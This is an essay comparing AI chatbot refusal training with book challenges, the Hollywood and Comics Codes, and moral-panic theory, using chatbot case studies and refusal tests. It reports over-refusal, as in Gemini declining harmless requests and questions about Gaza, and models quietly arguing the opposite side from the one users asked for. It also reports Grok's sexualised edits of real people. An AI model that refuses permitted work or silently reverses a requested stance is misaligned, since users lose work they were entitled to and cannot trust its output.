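# Whether AI refusal training repeats the patterns of book challenges and moral panics

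## Book challenges, refusal training and the question of inheritance

Companies that build AI chatbots train them to decline some requests. A chatbot may refuse to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, and may also refuse to write a sex scene or repeat a slur from a famous comedy routine. Libraries, schools, film studios and comics publishers have long faced demands to withhold material, and some critics think AI companies are repeating that history. They say that chatbots avoid the same themes that objectors have long singled out in books, that a handful of people decide for everyone, and that the rules tighten after each alarm and never loosen. Whether they are right depends partly on what is meant by some words that all sides use loosely.

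### Challenges, bans and moratoria

A book challenge is a documented attempt to have a library or school remove or restrict a book. Most challenges fail, according to the American Library Association's *Banned Book FAQ*. A book ban is a removal or restriction that took effect, though people disagree about how long it has to last. PEN America, a free-expression organisation that tracks removals in US public schools, defines bans broadly. In *The Normalization of Book Banning* (2025), it counts a book as banned if a school prohibits it outright, pulls it while a review is pending, or limits it to certain grades or to pupils with a parent's permission.

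The definition of a ban greatly affects the count. For the 2025–26 school year, PEN America counted 11,982 bans affecting 7,370 works, its highest total yet, as the Associated Press writer Hillel Italie reported in *PEN America* (2026). The library association, which counts only permanent removals, put the previous year's figure at about 5,600. The association also covers public libraries, so the two counts can't be used to check each other. Critics of PEN America's broader definition include the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which looked up the titles on PEN America's 2021–22 list and found that the same districts still listed 74 percent of them as available, according to MPR News' *What's a book ban anyway?* (2024). Both sides could be right about many of those books, because a novel that came back after three months of review, or that now requires a permission slip, belongs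 on PEN America's list and also appears in the school's catalogue.

The ground for a book challenge is the reason the objector gives, which may have little to do with what the book is about. *And Tango Makes Three* is a picture book about two male penguins who raise a chick, but PEN America reports that people seeking its removal have called it "sexually explicit". Anyone comparing book challenges with chatbot refusals has to decide whether to compare by theme or by stated ground, because a chatbot could write about a family with two fathers and still refuse everything explicit.

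A content moratorium is a period in which makers or distributors, under pressure, follow a rule against supplying a whole category of material, as Hollywood did under its Production Code and American comics publishers did under theirs. It is broader than a library ban, which removes a particular book that a librarian had already chosen. It also stops material before anyone has made it, and in that respect a chatbot's rules are closer to the film code than to anything a school board does.

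### Moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen introduced the concept of moral panic in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to seaside disturbances involving two youth subcultures, the Mods and the Rockers. In his account, a person or group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values, the mass media portray the threat in stereotypes, and editors, bishops and politicians oppose it. The alarm then fades, but it sometimes results in new laws.

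Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later drew up the standard list of criteria, which Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, sets out as follows:

- concern: some reported conduct or event causes anxiety;
- hostility: people cast those responsible as "folk devils";
- consensus: the negative reaction is broad and unified;
- disproportion: people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat it poses;
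- volatility: the panic flares up suddenly and can die down just as fast.

Disproportion is the hardest of these to establish. A reaction can be disproportionate even when the threat is real. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, give the example of methamphetamine, a harmful drug that also attracted exaggerated claims about instant addiction. But to call a reaction excessive, an observer needs an independent estimate of the danger, and Garland points out that the two sides often disagree about the moral stakes as well as the facts. He cites Philip Jenkins, a scholar who had spent a decade debunking scares and set out to debunk the one about child pornography on the internet, but concluded that the problem was real and neglected.

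The idea that a moral panic involves consensus fits today's book disputes badly. In 2024–25, PEN America found public opposition to removals in 70 of the 87 districts that had them. Garland would probably call this a culture war, in which social groups of comparable strength fight over whose values will prevail. Goode and Ben-Yehuda allow that a panic can grip one sector of society while leaving others bewildered. On either view, the label is weak evidence, because someone who calls a restriction the product of a moral panic has already assumed that the harm was small. With chatbot refusals, people often disagree about exactly that.

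Garland also notes that panics can leave behind systems of regulation that long outlast the alarm. Restrictions act as a ratchet when they tighten after each alarm and do not return to their earlier level.

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

Refusal training usually starts from a written policy in which the company names refusal categories, which are classes of request the chatbot should decline, such as weapons instructions or sexual material involving minors. People or other models then write example answers, including refusals, and the company trains the chatbot to imitate them. Next, paid raters, or sometimes another model, compare two or more responses to the same request and pick the better one, following written rater guidelines. The company uses this preference data to train a reward model, which scores new answers by how much a rater would probably like them, and then adjusts the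 chatbot so that its answers score higher. The chatbot acquires a general tendency rather than a list of forbidden topics to check, and this tendency carries over to requests that no rater saw. One result is over-refusal, in which the chatbot declines requests that the developer's own rules permit. Many products also have separate filters that can block a request or an answer regardless of what the model has learned.

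### The inheritance claim

Kariema El Touny makes the most direct case for inheritance in *Silenced by Design* (2026), an essay written for a programme of the European Network for AI Safety. El Touny argues that AI reflects humanity because its data come from what people have made public, and that a model's behaviour will also mirror the outlook and experience of the people who train it. El Touny concludes that AI systems show "an inherited tendency toward information control" when they give vague answers or block information.

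The essay places this claim within a long history of censorship, from the Roman office of the censor through the Catholic Church's index of prohibited books to the embedding of journalists with American troops in the Gulf wars. (The history is not always reliable. It dates the Supreme Court's Pentagon Papers ruling to 1979 instead of 1971.) El Touny argues that the methods changed while the purpose, controlling what people may know, stayed the same. If that is right, AI companies are similar to older censors, but the similarity doesn't show that chatbots inherited anything from them. Showing that would require tracing how it was passed on.

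The direct evidence is thin. El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise two publications about the use of AI in the war in Gaza. One was an article in the online magazine *+972* about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, and the other was a report from the SETA Foundation, a think tank. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content", and declined again when El Touny repeated the request before publication. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok supplied summaries without any warning. El Touny then ran a short online survey to collect other refusals. The essay describes two cases but doesn't give the number of respondents. In one case, Gemini would not complete a learner's assignment but offered to explain it. In the other, ChatGPT refused a question about a technical control in the US government's AI Action Plan, then answered after the user rephrased it.

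None of these examples involves the sort of theme that gets a novel pulled from a school library. If anything, the Copilot case counts against the inheritance claim. Developers train the leading models on much of the same public text, so a tendency absorbed from that text should appear in more than one model, but three of the four showed no sign of it. El Touny interprets the refusal partly as a system-level block imposed by the developer. If that is right, the refusal may have come from a filter rather than from training.

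Later in the essay El Touny offers a different and, to my mind as to most readers', more ordinary cause.

Companies fear lawsuits, fines and bad press, and a refusal exposes them to less risk than a damaging answer. This incentive would exist without any history of book banning.

An essay in Time from early 2024 has an example much closer to the library disputes. Its writers asked ChatGPT and Gemini about Lenny Bruce, the American comedian who was convicted of obscenity and posthumously pardoned in 2003. Both chatbots praised him as groundbreaking but refused to give examples of how he had pushed the limits of free speech. ChatGPT's stated reason was that it could not provide slurs, blasphemy, sexual language or profanity. In this case the chatbots did avoid the material that had got Bruce into trouble. Still, the example covers only one comedian and two chatbots, in versions long since replaced,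 and the essay suggests a commercial motive, namely caution after the "techlash", the public anger at social media companies that began in 2016.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

If chatbot refusals resemble book challenges in some respect, the resemblance could have arisen in at least three ways, and each leads to different expectations.

Inheritance means that older norms pass into the model. This could happen through the training text, which contains much writing about what is indecent or unsuitable for children; through raters, who bring their own sense of what is offensive; or through guidelines, whose writers may borrow categories from film ratings or broadcasting rules. If it did, we would expect chatbots to refuse the same themes that people challenge in books, including themes for which nobody has shown much harm, since a norm can be passed on without the reasons for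 it.

Convergence means that distributors under similar pressure come to behave alike, whether or not they have learned anything from one another. A school district or an AI company that supplies something offensive gets angry letters, headlines and perhaps a lawsuit, while people who go without something useful seldom complain as loudly. PEN America identified 2,520 bans in 2024–25 that the existence or threat of state laws had influenced, and judged that only 3 percent of them followed from a law that required the removal. It attributed the other 97 percent to districts' fear of being out of compliance, in some cases with laws that had not passed or that courts had blocked. PEN America campaigns against book bans, and fear is its own reading of the districts' motives, but one would expect a cautious institution to behave this way when facing a vague rule. If convergence is the right explanation,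 AI companies and school districts should both use vague standards, restrict material before anyone complains, and leave wide margins for safety. The themes they restrict need not match, because AI companies and school boards hear from different people, so a chatbot might discuss sexuality freely and become evasive about elections.

Common cause means that some content is harmful in both settings, and that people in each have noticed. Garland makes a similar point about child abuse. The satanic ritual abuse scare rested on unsubstantiated claims, but ordinary child abuse is real and would have led to condemnation and control even without hysteria once it became visible. If common cause is the explanation, refusals and challenges should overlap strongly where the evidence of harm is strong, and little or not at all where it is weak.

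*And Tango Makes Three* is a reasonable test case. A chatbot that had inherited the objectors' norms would hesitate to write a similar story for small children. Under the common-cause explanation, it would write the story readily unless someone could show that such stories do harm. Under convergence, its response would depend on whether the company expected more trouble from writing the story or from refusing.

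Common cause, convergence and inheritance can be hard to distinguish in practice. A company afraid of complaints may copy an old rating system because it is readily available, which is both convergence and inheritance. Different refusal categories may also have different origins. Showing a common cause requires a measure of harm that both sides would accept, the same difficulty that arises in judging disproportion. The best evidence for inheritance would therefore be an overlap between refused and challenged themes that neither demonstrated harm nor present-day pressure can explain.

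### Expressive content and hazard content

Much of the apparent likeness and difference between book challenges and refusal training comes from mixing two kinds of material. Expressive content is stories, images, ideas and opinions that people object to for what they depict or say. Hazard content is information that people object to because it could help someone cause physical, digital or financial damage. Ellen Hopkins's *Crank*, a novel about drug addiction that Italie lists among the frequent targets of removal, is expressive content, while a recipe for methamphetamine is hazard content. A researcher who filed both under "drugs" would conclude that school boards and AI companies agree, even though they are worried about different things.

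Some material, such as sexual images of real children, doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. These images harm the children in them whatever the viewer does next, so the objection goes well beyond what the images express, but they aren't instructions for anything. The Time essay treats them, along with blueprints for chemical and biological weapons, as things that most people agree a chatbot should not produce. It objects to the much vaguer kinds of "harm" that companies have added.

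The moratoria in film and comics mostly concerned expressive content, as do book challenges, so both offer little guidance on refusals to help with weapons or hacking. American law has a few precedents for hazardous content, and two are especially useful.

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had put together from public sources. The government sued to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March, and Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction on 28 March. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes the decision as one of few in American history to prevent the publication of a story. The Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Progressive,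 Inc* (1979), dismissed the appeal on 1 October, and the magazine ran the article in November, as Parker (2009) recounts in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

The other case began in 1993, when James Perry killed three people in a murder for hire, using as his guide a 130-page book called *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, which argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech was a complete defence. The Fourth Circuit, in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (1997), held that the First Amendment did not bar a civil claim for aiding and abetting. The decision let the suit go ahead without settling whether Paladin was liable. A law-school note, *Rice v. Paladin Enters. Inc*, calls it a "case of first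 impression", meaning that no earlier decision had settled the question. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recorded in *United States of America*.

The Fourth Circuit's reasoning comes close to the distinction between expressive and hazard content. As the First Amendment Encyclopedia explains, the court relied on Supreme Court precedent that the First Amendment protects teaching in the abstract that violence is morally right, but does not protect preparing people to commit it. The judges found *Hit Man* unprotected because of its detailed instructions. A novel about a contract killer, however bloody or admiring, would ordinarily be protected.

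## How public pressure became content rules in film, comics and chatbots

The disputes over *The Progressive* and *Hit Man* went to court, but American film studios and comics publishers wrote rules for themselves after outsiders threatened boycotts or legislation. Businesses that delivered their work to audiences, such as cinema chains and magazine wholesalers, then refused anything without a seal of approval. AI companies have also shut off whole kinds of output after public complaints, but they have no common code or seal, and the company that makes a chatbot usually also delivers it to users.

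### The Production Code

Film censorship in the United States began with governments. Chicago passed the first ordinance in 1907, and the Supreme Court held in 1915 that states could censor films. In the 1920s, seven states and many cities had boards that could cut or ban films. More than 60 percent of domestic sales came from places with such boards, as Maltby explains in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, so studios wasted money when they shot scenes the boards would remove.

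In 1922 the large studios set up a trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, under Will Hays, a former postmaster general. In 1927 a committee of studio executives compiled a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls" from the cuts that state and foreign censors were already making. The studios wanted to avoid filming what they couldn't sell, and past cuts were the easiest guide to that. Hollywood films showed married couples sleeping in single beds because the British Board of Film Censors required it.

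In March 1930, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America adopted a fuller code, *The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930 (Hays Code)*. It opens with the principle that no picture should "lower the moral standards of those who see it". The code banned nudity, scenes of childbirth, sexual relationships between black and white people, and "sex perversion", which included homosexuality. Films could not ridicule a religious faith or use a minister as a villain.

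Most of these clauses concerned expressive content, but a few concerned hazards. Films were not to show in detail how to crack a safe, dynamite a train or smuggle goods, and according to an appendix of reasons, the treatment of crime must not "teach methods of crime". The drafters listed this worry about imitation alongside lustful kissing and gave no sign that they thought it needed a different kind of evidence.

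The drafters also argued in the appendix that films needed stricter rules than books because a film reached everyone at once, including children and criminals. They thought adults-only screenings worked poorly. A chatbot company has a similar problem if it can't tell who is typing.

For four years the association's officials could do little more than advise, mostly by warning studios what the boards would cut. Maltby argues that the studios had nonetheless been adjusting films to the Code for years before 1934, and that the outrage that year was largely the work of people with specific aims. This contradicts nearly all of the traditional account, in which the studios ignored the Code until an outraged Catholic public made them comply in 1934.

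Joseph Breen, who already worked for Hays, thought producers would never take the Code seriously without outside pressure, so he and Martin Quigley, a Catholic trade publisher, helped plan a campaign with sympathetic clergy. On 11 April 1934 a committee of bishops announced the Legion of Decency, whose members signed a pledge to avoid indecent films. The trade paper *Variety* warned that about half of the country's 20 million Catholics could be counted as supporters, according to Reason. The only sizeable boycott was in Philadelphia, where Warner Bros., the last studio holding out against Breen, owned many cinemas. Receipts there reportedly fell by 40 percent.

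The association gave in on 13 June, nine weeks after the Legion's launch. It put Breen in charge of a new Production Code Administration, and its members agreed not to release any film without a certificate from that office. The bishops' committee also asked for a $25,000 fine. The association agreed but never collected one, and Maltby thinks trying to collect one would probably have broken antitrust law.

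Cinemas were the code's main enforcers. The studios owned most of the big chains, and Today in Civil Liberties History's *Notorious Movie Censorship Code Adopted* describes an agreement that those chains would not show a film without the seal. A producer who defied Breen could still make the film but would have almost nowhere to show it. Hays said that 98 percent of films in American circulation carried the seal by the late 1930s, according to the reference entry *Production Code Administration (Hays Office)*.

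Once the system was running, it also protected people whom no moralist had mentioned. When Breen reviewed the script of *His Girl Friday* in 1939, he wanted to remove the word "lousy" and any hint that one character was a prostitute. He also warned that the story might offend newspapermen, whose professional associations had complained about earlier films, and the director agreed to cut the drunken reporters. Breen's office was concerned that the press could make trouble for the studios, not that drunken reporters would corrupt the young. This is how a nervous distributor would behave under the convergence explanation.

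By Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic, the campaign of 1934 showed plenty of concern and hostility, and there is decent evidence that it was also disproportionate. A reform group had sponsored the Payne Fund Studies, a five-year research programme on how films affected children. The researchers found that films could stir emotions and shift attitudes, but that the effects depended on a child's age and social situation. They also found that films mostly reinforced values the audience already held. The reform group played down these qualifications in its publicity. A popular digest of the research, *Our Movie-Made Children*, instead reproduced the most lurid confessions of young people who blamed films for crime or sex.

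Volatility fits less well, because the campaigners had spent months preparing what seemed a sudden outburst. The studios also had financial and legal reasons to give way. The industry was close to bankruptcy in early 1933, and it feared federal regulation and antitrust suits more than it feared the bishops. Maltby argues that Hays used the crisis to get the discipline he had always wanted from producers. Many Catholics who signed the pledge were no doubt sincerely alarmed, but their alarm explains the timing of the rule better than its content, which had been in print since 1930.

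Two Supreme Court rulings weakened the system. The first, in 1948, led to the separation of the studios from their cinemas. The second, in 1952, gave films First Amendment protection, which reduced the threat of government censorship. In October 1968 the association, by then called the MPAA, announced that ratings of G, M, R or X would replace the Code on 1 November.

Ratings let a film reach adults without having to suit children, but filmmakers still had to go through a ratings office to reach many cinemas. Many chains refuse unrated films even now, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The new office was run by the same censors who had enforced the Code, according to *The Rise of the Rating System* (2019). An X was thought to halve a film's attendance and an R to cut it by a fifth, so directors kept negotiating with the censors. A filmmaker who defied them now lost part of the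 audience, rather than nearly all of it as under the Code.

### The Comics Code

Comics drew complaints almost as soon as they appeared in the 1930s. Teachers were the first to object, according to Nyberg, a historian of the Comics Code. They thought comics spoiled children's reading, and they disliked that children could now choose what to read. Church and civic groups objected to scantily clad women and glamorous villains. After the Second World War, public worry about juvenile delinquency led psychiatrists to join the critics. One of them, Fredric Wertham of New York, wanted to stop the sale of comics to children.

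Comics publishers tried a code in 1948, but only a third of them signed up. According to History Matters' *Good Shall Triumph over Evil*, several states debated laws but passed none, partly because the Supreme Court had struck down a ban on crime literature that year. With legislation so difficult, the critics' best hope was to frighten the industry into regulating itself.

Wertham's book *Seduction of the Innocent* came out in the spring of 1954. A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings in New York on 21 and 22 April and 4 June. When a senator pressed him, William Gaines, the publisher of EC Comics, said that a cover showing a severed head and a bloody axe was in good taste for a horror comic. The exchange made the front page of the *New York Times*. The subcommittee warned that if self-regulation failed, "other ways and means" would be found to protect children. The publishers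 adopted a new code on 26 October, less than five months after the last hearing.

The code covered far more than crime and horror. Good had to triumph over evil "in every instance", and stories could not portray police and judges in a way that created disrespect for authority. The code banned vampires, ghouls and werewolves. The word "crime" could not be much larger than the other words in a title, and "horror" and "terror" could not appear in a title at all. Publishers were to use good grammar where possible. A final clause prohibited anything not listed that violated the "spirit and intent" of the code.

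Some of the comics code's wording came from Hollywood's film code. The film code forbade "sex perversion or any inference to it", and the comics code forbade "sex perversion or any inference to same". The film code barred passion that would "stimulate the lower and baser element", and the comics code barred romance that would stimulate "the lower and baser emotions". The comics code also has versions of the film code's rules against explaining criminal methods. The shared phrases are much better evidence of borrowing than a general resemblance between two lists of forbidden themes, because independent drafters would be unlikely to choose the same odd wording.

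The wholesalers who supplied newsagents enforced the code by handling only comics with the seal, except those from a few trusted publishers such as Dell. Gaines at first refused to join the association but gave in when wholesalers would not carry his comics. He resigned in October 1955 after a dispute over one story. In one of three surviving accounts of the dispute, the reviewers had objected to a black astronaut with sweat on his face. Gaines closed his comic-book business and turned to *Mad*, a magazine the code did not cover. Other publishers also closed, though Nyberg adds that television and distribution problems were hurting sales too.

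Wertham's evidence was worse than his critics had suspected. His papers became widely available to researchers only in 2010, and Tilley (2012), in *Seducing the Innocent*, compared his case notes with what he published. According to a passage quoted in SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric*, Tilley concluded that Wertham had "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence".

According to the Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, Wertham blamed comics for the truancy of a 13-year-old girl, Dorothy, without mentioning that she belonged to a gang, had a reading disability and had run away from home. He had never met Dorothy, who was a colleague's patient. He also presented remarks by one 15-year-old, Carlisle, as coming from five different boys.

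Wertham had also claimed that every delinquent child he studied read comics. Market surveys of the time found that more than 90 percent of American children read them, so almost any group of children would have given him the same result.

Tilley's findings discredit Wertham's case, but they don't prove that comics were harmless. In the original notes, Carlisle calls one comic instructive about burglaries and holdups. He also says that films taught him about robbery, which Wertham left out. Nyberg defends Wertham up to a point, arguing that he based his case on a broader view of how culture shapes behaviour, but used anecdotes instead in his magazine articles because they would move readers. That may be fair to Wertham as a psychiatrist, but it is a weaker defence of the campaign, which won public support with those anecdotes.

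Comics fit the moral panic criteria better than film does. The adults who took an interest, from juvenile court judges to the national parent-teacher association, broadly agreed that comics were harmful, and publishers such as Gaines faced plenty of hostility. The claims of harm went far beyond the evidence. About 200 children wrote to the Senate subcommittee to defend their comics, and some pointed out that Shakespeare was full of murder too. Most of those Tilley tracked down decades later had never received a reply.

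Publishers revised the code twice. Marvel asked for permission to print a Spider-Man story about drug abuse and did not get it, but the request led to a review. A looser code took effect on 1 February 1971. It relaxed the rules on crime and allowed horror stories again, though not the word "horror" in titles. Marvel printed the drug story without the seal that spring, and the association added a section on how to depict drugs.

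In the 1980s DC threatened to drop the Comics Code seal because it found the 1971 code embarrassing. The Comics Magazine Association of America responded in 1989 with a public statement of principles and a separate set of detailed rules, and forbade anyone to release the rules. The 1989 text was the first version of the code to mention homosexuality openly, according to Gay League's *Sealed with Approval 1989*.

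By then the seal mattered much less. Specialist comic shops ordered through their own distributors, which supplied unsealed titles, so publishers could reach readers without the old wholesalers. Marvel left the system in 2001, and DC and Archie, the last two members using the seal, dropped it in 2011. The alarm over comics had faded more than half a century earlier, but the code lasted because the wholesalers kept asking for the seal, and publishers stopped following it only when they found another way to sell.

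### Four chatbot suspensions

Google's case began with a complaint about too much caution. In early February 2024, the company let its Gemini chatbot create images of people. Users soon found that it seemed reluctant to draw white people, even when they asked for Vikings, British kings or Nazi soldiers. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). By 22 February, Google had stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

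The next day, Google executive Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests outright. Google responded with a broader refusal, blocking the model from generating any images of people. This was the safest course for the company because it prevented Gemini from making embarrassing pictures of people that users could post.

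The pause lasted about six months. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive promised staff updated product guidelines and better checks before launches. On 28 August, the company announced that Gemini would again generate images of people, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Paying customers got access first. Google's *New in Gemini* lists what stayed off limits, including photorealistic images of identifiable individuals and any depiction of minors. Google had wanted to avoid depictions of real people and sexually explicit images from the start, so the outcry can't explain all of these limits.

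The episode was as sudden as a moral panic and had some of its hostility, with Google's staff as the folk devils. But the pictures were real, and Google agreed that they were wrong. Any exaggeration lay in the further claim that the company had set out to erase white people from history, since Google blamed a badly tested adjustment. The remedy was more clearly disproportionate, because for half a year it also blocked pictures nobody had complained about, such as a drawing of a person walking a dog.

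OpenAI's pause in October 2025 was much narrower. Users of its Sora video app, launched on 30 September, had been making degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and King's estate objected. On 16 October, OpenAI and the estate announced in a joint statement that the app would stop generating King's likeness while the company strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. They gave no date for lifting the pause. OpenAI acknowledged a free-speech interest in depicting historical figures but said that families should ultimately control how such likenesses are used.

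It is hard to call this a panic, because the complaint came from the people with the closest connection to King, it concerned videos that existed, and the remedy covered only him. The case also shows how much depends on who complains. King has a famous name and an estate with lawyers, but most dead people who might appear in a video have neither. The rule also blocked respectful videos along with degrading ones, as restrictions on a whole category usually do.

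Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, moved far more slowly but went further. A 14-year-old user in Florida, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. His mother sued the company that October, and other families followed. On 28 October 2025, two senators introduced a bill to bar minors from AI companions. The next day, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It presented the change as lasting and still let teenagers use other features, such as making videos and stories.

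The deaths were real, and loudness alone doesn't make the alarm a panic. Judging whether the response was proportionate would require knowing how often heavy use of chatbot characters made young people's distress worse, and how often it relieved distress that would otherwise have gone unheard. A few terrible cases aren't enough to establish how often either happened. Wertham's records stayed closed for decades, so no one could check the anecdotes in *Seduction of the Innocent* against them, which suggests the value of seeking records early. The families' lawsuits at least offered a way to test the claims against chat logs.

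Of these cases, Grok fits the moral panic label least well. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January 2026, about three weeks after the trend took off, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers.

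European law then went further than the company had. An amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force since July 2026, bans "nudification" apps, which make sexualised images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced that the ban had begun to apply on 2 December, which means X can't lawfully bring back the old behaviour in Europe.

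The Grok case involved concern, a great deal of hostility, and broader agreement than any of the other chatbot cases. The only element of a moral panic it lacked was disproportion. Making and posting the images already harmed the people shown, so critics did not need to predict later harm. The restriction also matched the scope of the complaint fairly closely. Garland observed that panics leave lasting regulation behind, but a law that outlasts an outcry does not prove that the outcry was a panic, because the law may prohibit something bad.

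Film and comics had gatekeepers that could shut disobedient filmmakers and publishers out of the market. None of the four AI companies faced anything quite like that. Each wrote its own rule, fearing some mixture of lost customers, lawsuits and regulators. Google, OpenAI and X did not have to get a whole industry to agree, which helps explain why their rules came so quickly. Separate rules also mean that one company's restriction need not apply at the others, unless they copy it.

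### Do AI companies copy one another's limits?

The best-known early test, Zeff and Germain's *We Tested AI Censorship*, put 20 controversial prompts to five chatbots for the technology site Gizmodo in March 2024. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI each refused the same three prompts, which were about the most popular pornography sites in the United States, how to hotwire a car, and how to extract the drug DMT. Gemini refused those three and seven others, while Grok refused none. Some answers were also similar, such as ChatGPT's and Grok's almost identically worded descriptions of China's treatment of the Uyghurs. Zeff and Germain concluded that companies were copying one another to avoid attention.

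They did not show any copying, and four of the companies declined to comment while the fifth did not respond. Two of the three shared refusals came from prompts supplied by Adversa AI, a firm publishing its own research on chatbot safeguards, so they may have been chosen because chatbots tended to refuse them. Both are requests for hazard content, where the common-cause explanation predicts agreement. The third, about pornography, is more interesting because a list of popular websites is hardly dangerous and any search engine will supply one. Still, four cautious companies could each have decided independently not to let their chatbot recommend pornography.

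The near-identical answers are stranger, but models that learn from much of the same public text sometimes produce similar sentences, and by 2024 that text included a good deal of ChatGPT's own writing. Grok could have picked up ChatGPT's phrasing without anyone at xAI deciding to imitate it. That would be a kind of inheritance, but from another chatbot, and Grok evidently didn't pick up ChatGPT's refusals along with the phrasing.

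Gemini's seven additional refusals seem to be a result of Google's bad month. It refused to answer where Gaza is or whether undocumented immigrants help the American economy, though the other four models answered both questions. The reporters suspected that a separate filter was blocking these questions before they reached the model. The test used only 20 prompts and ran each one once, so it can't show how common such behavior was, and all the models tested are long out of date.

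Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University ran a more systematic test for a report on AI and free expression by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025). They sampled 50 headlines from 30 news sources popular with American readers, ranging from the *New York Times* to Infowars, and used AI models to turn them into 264 opinion questions. They then asked four models (GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) to argue both yes and no to each question, once as a direct answer and once as a social media post. None of the models refused any of the requests.

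Greene and Shapiro also looked for a less visible kind of restriction, in which a model writes the opposite of what the user asked for. This was rare in direct answers but not in social media posts. When asked for posts arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek argued "yes" 22 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for Gemini. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4o itself classified the stances, and it agreed with human coders 89 percent of the time. The gap between Gemini and the other two is probably too large to come from classification errors.

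All four models sometimes reversed posts on LGBT topics, for example when asked to say that people should be ashamed of being bisexual. Here the models reversed an attack, whereas people who challenge library books often object to sympathetic portrayals of gay characters. GPT-4o also reversed four out of five posts arguing against free-speech principles. Five questions is a very small sample, but a model that had simply absorbed the old prohibitions would not be expected to make these changes.

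Greene and Shapiro think that company choices explain most of the variation. They reason that the big commercial models probably learn from similar data, so differences in behaviour must come largely from later design decisions. That seems likely, although the companies publish too little about their data for anyone to check how similar it is. The variation also suggests that the companies did not copy each other wholesale, since close imitators would not differ so much from topic to topic.

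In the test, a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, wrote that China promotes peace when it was asked to accuse China of destabilising the Middle East by supplying Iran with materials for missile fuel. Government pressure could easily explain this, but so could the company guessing at what its government wants, and the test was not designed to measure state pressure. It is also hard to separate pressure from guesswork in Hollywood, where studios followed the wishes of censors who had not yet seen the film.

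Democratic governments can also cause this guessing by writing vague laws. Keller, in *Regulating platform risk and design*, argues that laws telling online platforms to reduce "risk" or improve "design" push them to remove lawful speech. Keller asked ChatGPT how a platform should comply with the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill then before the US Senate. ChatGPT listed nine categories of content to keep from children, including several that the First Amendment protects. Keller accepts that a chatbot's legal advice proves little about the law, but nervous compliance staff might well read the bill the same way. Keller also cites an earlier US law, SESTA/FOSTA, whose unclear rules led platforms to take down lawful sexual material and discussions of sex work. The senators of 1954 had a similar effect on comics publishers, who banned werewolves although the senators never specified their "other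 ways and means".

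## Which books are challenged, on what grounds and by whom

Texas Senate Bill 13, passed in 2025, prohibits "profane" and "indecent" material in school libraries, but these terms are vague. The New Braunfels school district responded by pulling presidential memoirs, *The Three Musketeers* and Guinness World Records books, according to KSAT's *Records show New Braunfels ISD pulling restricting more books* (2026). The district had publicly listed about 450 titles that it had removed or was reviewing, but records obtained by a Texas nonprofit suggested that many more books were affected. Any count of challenged books depends on what libraries disclose and who investigates.

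### How the two main records are made

The American Library Association collects confidential reports from library workers and adds cases from news stories. Its count of bans excludes temporary removals and weeding, the routine discarding of stock under a written policy (American Library Association, *Censorship by the Numbers*, 2026).

PEN America also relies on reports and news stories. It counts a title banned in one district as one ban, however many copies the schools owned. It does not count a book again in later years if the book stays off the shelves, so its annual figure includes only new removals.

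| | American Library Association | PEN America |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries covered | Public, school and university | Public schools |
| Latest period | Calendar year 2025 | School year 2025–26 |
| Removal during a review | Not a ban | A ban |
| Parental permission required | Counted separately | A ban |
| Latest number of bans | 5,668 | 11,982 |
| Different titles | 4,235 challenged | 7,370 banned |

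Much of the confusion in press reports comes from using the word "books" to count bans. If three districts remove the same novel, that makes three bans but one title. The figure in The Advocate's headline, *Public schools banned a record 12,000 books this year* (2026), is a count of bans. Ardary's (2026) figure of 8,193 "books" for Texas, in *Texas schools banned more than 8,000 books, report says*, is also a count of bans.

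The American Library Association uses "banned" just as loosely. It reports 5,668 "books banned", but people challenged only 4,235 different titles that year, so the figure must count some titles more than once. The association describes the 5,668 as 66 percent of the total challenged, which is right only if the total is 8,596. That total appears in small print in the infographic version of the association's *Censorship by the Numbers*, and it counts a title again each time someone targets it. In another 920 cases, libraries kept the book but restricted access to it.

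The 66 percent success rate was the highest since 1990, and it means the association's general statement that most challenges fail no longer fits its own data.

Other discrepancies are trivial. The American Library Association's data page gives the share of challenged titles that represent the lives of LGBTQ people or people of colour as 39 percent, while its press release (American Library Association, 2026) gives 40 percent. The unrounded figure is 39.5 percent (1,671 of 4,235). A PEN America press release gives 6,780 bans for 2024–25, while the full report gives 6,870, presumably because someone swapped two digits.

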